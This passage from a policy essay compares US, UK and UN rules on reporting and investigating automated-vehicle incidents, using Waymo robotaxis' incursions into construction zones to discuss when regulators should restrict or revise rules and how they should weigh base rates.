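| | United States | United Kingdom | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies report serious crashes within five days and less serious ones monthly, and must report safety defects | New regulations will set the details; withholding safety information can be a crime | Manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car |
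| Investigation | The NTSB, which can make recommendations but not enforce them | Inspectors appointed by the transport secretary | Left to each country |
| Power to restrict | NHTSA through recalls, states through permits | The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation | The approving authority |
| Status | In force | Most duties await regulations expected in the second half of 2027 | In force for automated lane keeping |

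The five-day limit comes from the version of NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting that took effect in June 2025. The order doesn't require a report when a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything, however close it comes to the workers. Waymo gave its detailed account of the April incursions in its June recall filing, after concluding that the software was defective. California's wider reporting rules may narrow this gap, but an incursion without a system failure, hard braking or a stalled car could still go unreported.

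Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is more ambitious. The transport secretary must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes and reduce the risk, not to assign blame. This encourages witnesses to speak openly and lets inspectors criticise a rule even when everyone followed it. However, the transport secretary both appoints the inspectors and sets the safety standard they may need to criticise. The NTSB is more independent because it is separate from the US Department of Transportation. The British system is also untested, since ministers haven't authorised any vehicles yet. The government still has to settle the argument over near misses described earlier.

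Under Regulation 157, manufacturers must monitor their cars on the road and report critical incidents, which include collisions and possible gaps in safety. An incursion without a crash could count as a safety gap, but the manufacturer makes the initial judgement and may interpret the term narrowly. Each car must also record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

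A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general and require companies to report how those systems perform in service. A working party approved the draft in January 2026, but it isn't binding yet because UN vehicle regulations take at least six months to come into force after governments adopt them. The United States doesn't take part in the system of mutual vehicle approvals these regulations depend on, so American companies would have to follow the new rules only in countries that apply them.

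### How often to revise

Companies can fairly object that frequent revision is expensive. Waymo has had to withdraw its freeway service twice in a year. Each new rule may require new tests and a new safety case, which a small company will find harder to afford than Alphabet will. Frequent revision also makes learning harder. If an authority changes three rules in a month and incursions stop, nobody will know which change worked.

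An authority can limit these costs by reviewing its goals on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and acting in between only when a recorded warning sign passes its threshold. Targeted restrictions also help, as when Waymo's cars could keep driving on city streets. The software is fairly quick to change, and Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in two weeks. Proving that an update works takes more effort, but people on the road bear the risk if the company skips that step. Construction workers had no say in whether the June fix was good enough.

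The other objection is that regulators react to vivid events and neglect base rates. A video of a robotaxi dodging the police gets far more attention than the crashes that didn't happen. If Waymo's cars still passed 10,000 construction zones a day in the autumn, 11 incursions in 40 days would be about one for every 36,000 zones passed. If the restriction makes people take human-driven cars on the same freeways, some of them may get hurt. A regulator should estimate that harm and publish the estimate with its order.

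But the available base rates don't show that the restriction was a mistake. The 10,000 daily passages include city streets, so the rate on freeways must be higher. The study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles covered only surface streets, and the company's freeway service is too new and has been interrupted too often to have much of a record. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. If we treat the 11 autumn incursions as independent, the lack of injuries is compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per incursion.

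The video probably added to the pressure on the DMV, but the department's stated reason was a pattern of incursions that continued after an earlier fix. It would be easier to tell whether the pattern or the publicity mattered more if the DMV had announced in advance how many incursions would lead to a restriction. Setting a threshold in advance also protects companies, because the regulator would have to explain any decision to act before it was reached.

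Councillors in the West Midlands who might have put off acting on statistics responded promptly to a ten-second clip of a near miss. That was helpful in Coventry because residents' complaints and the sensor data agreed. But a clip from a fairly safe junction could be just as persuasive and draw money away from junctions that need it more, so officials who show a clip should also show how often such near misses happen there and at other junctions.
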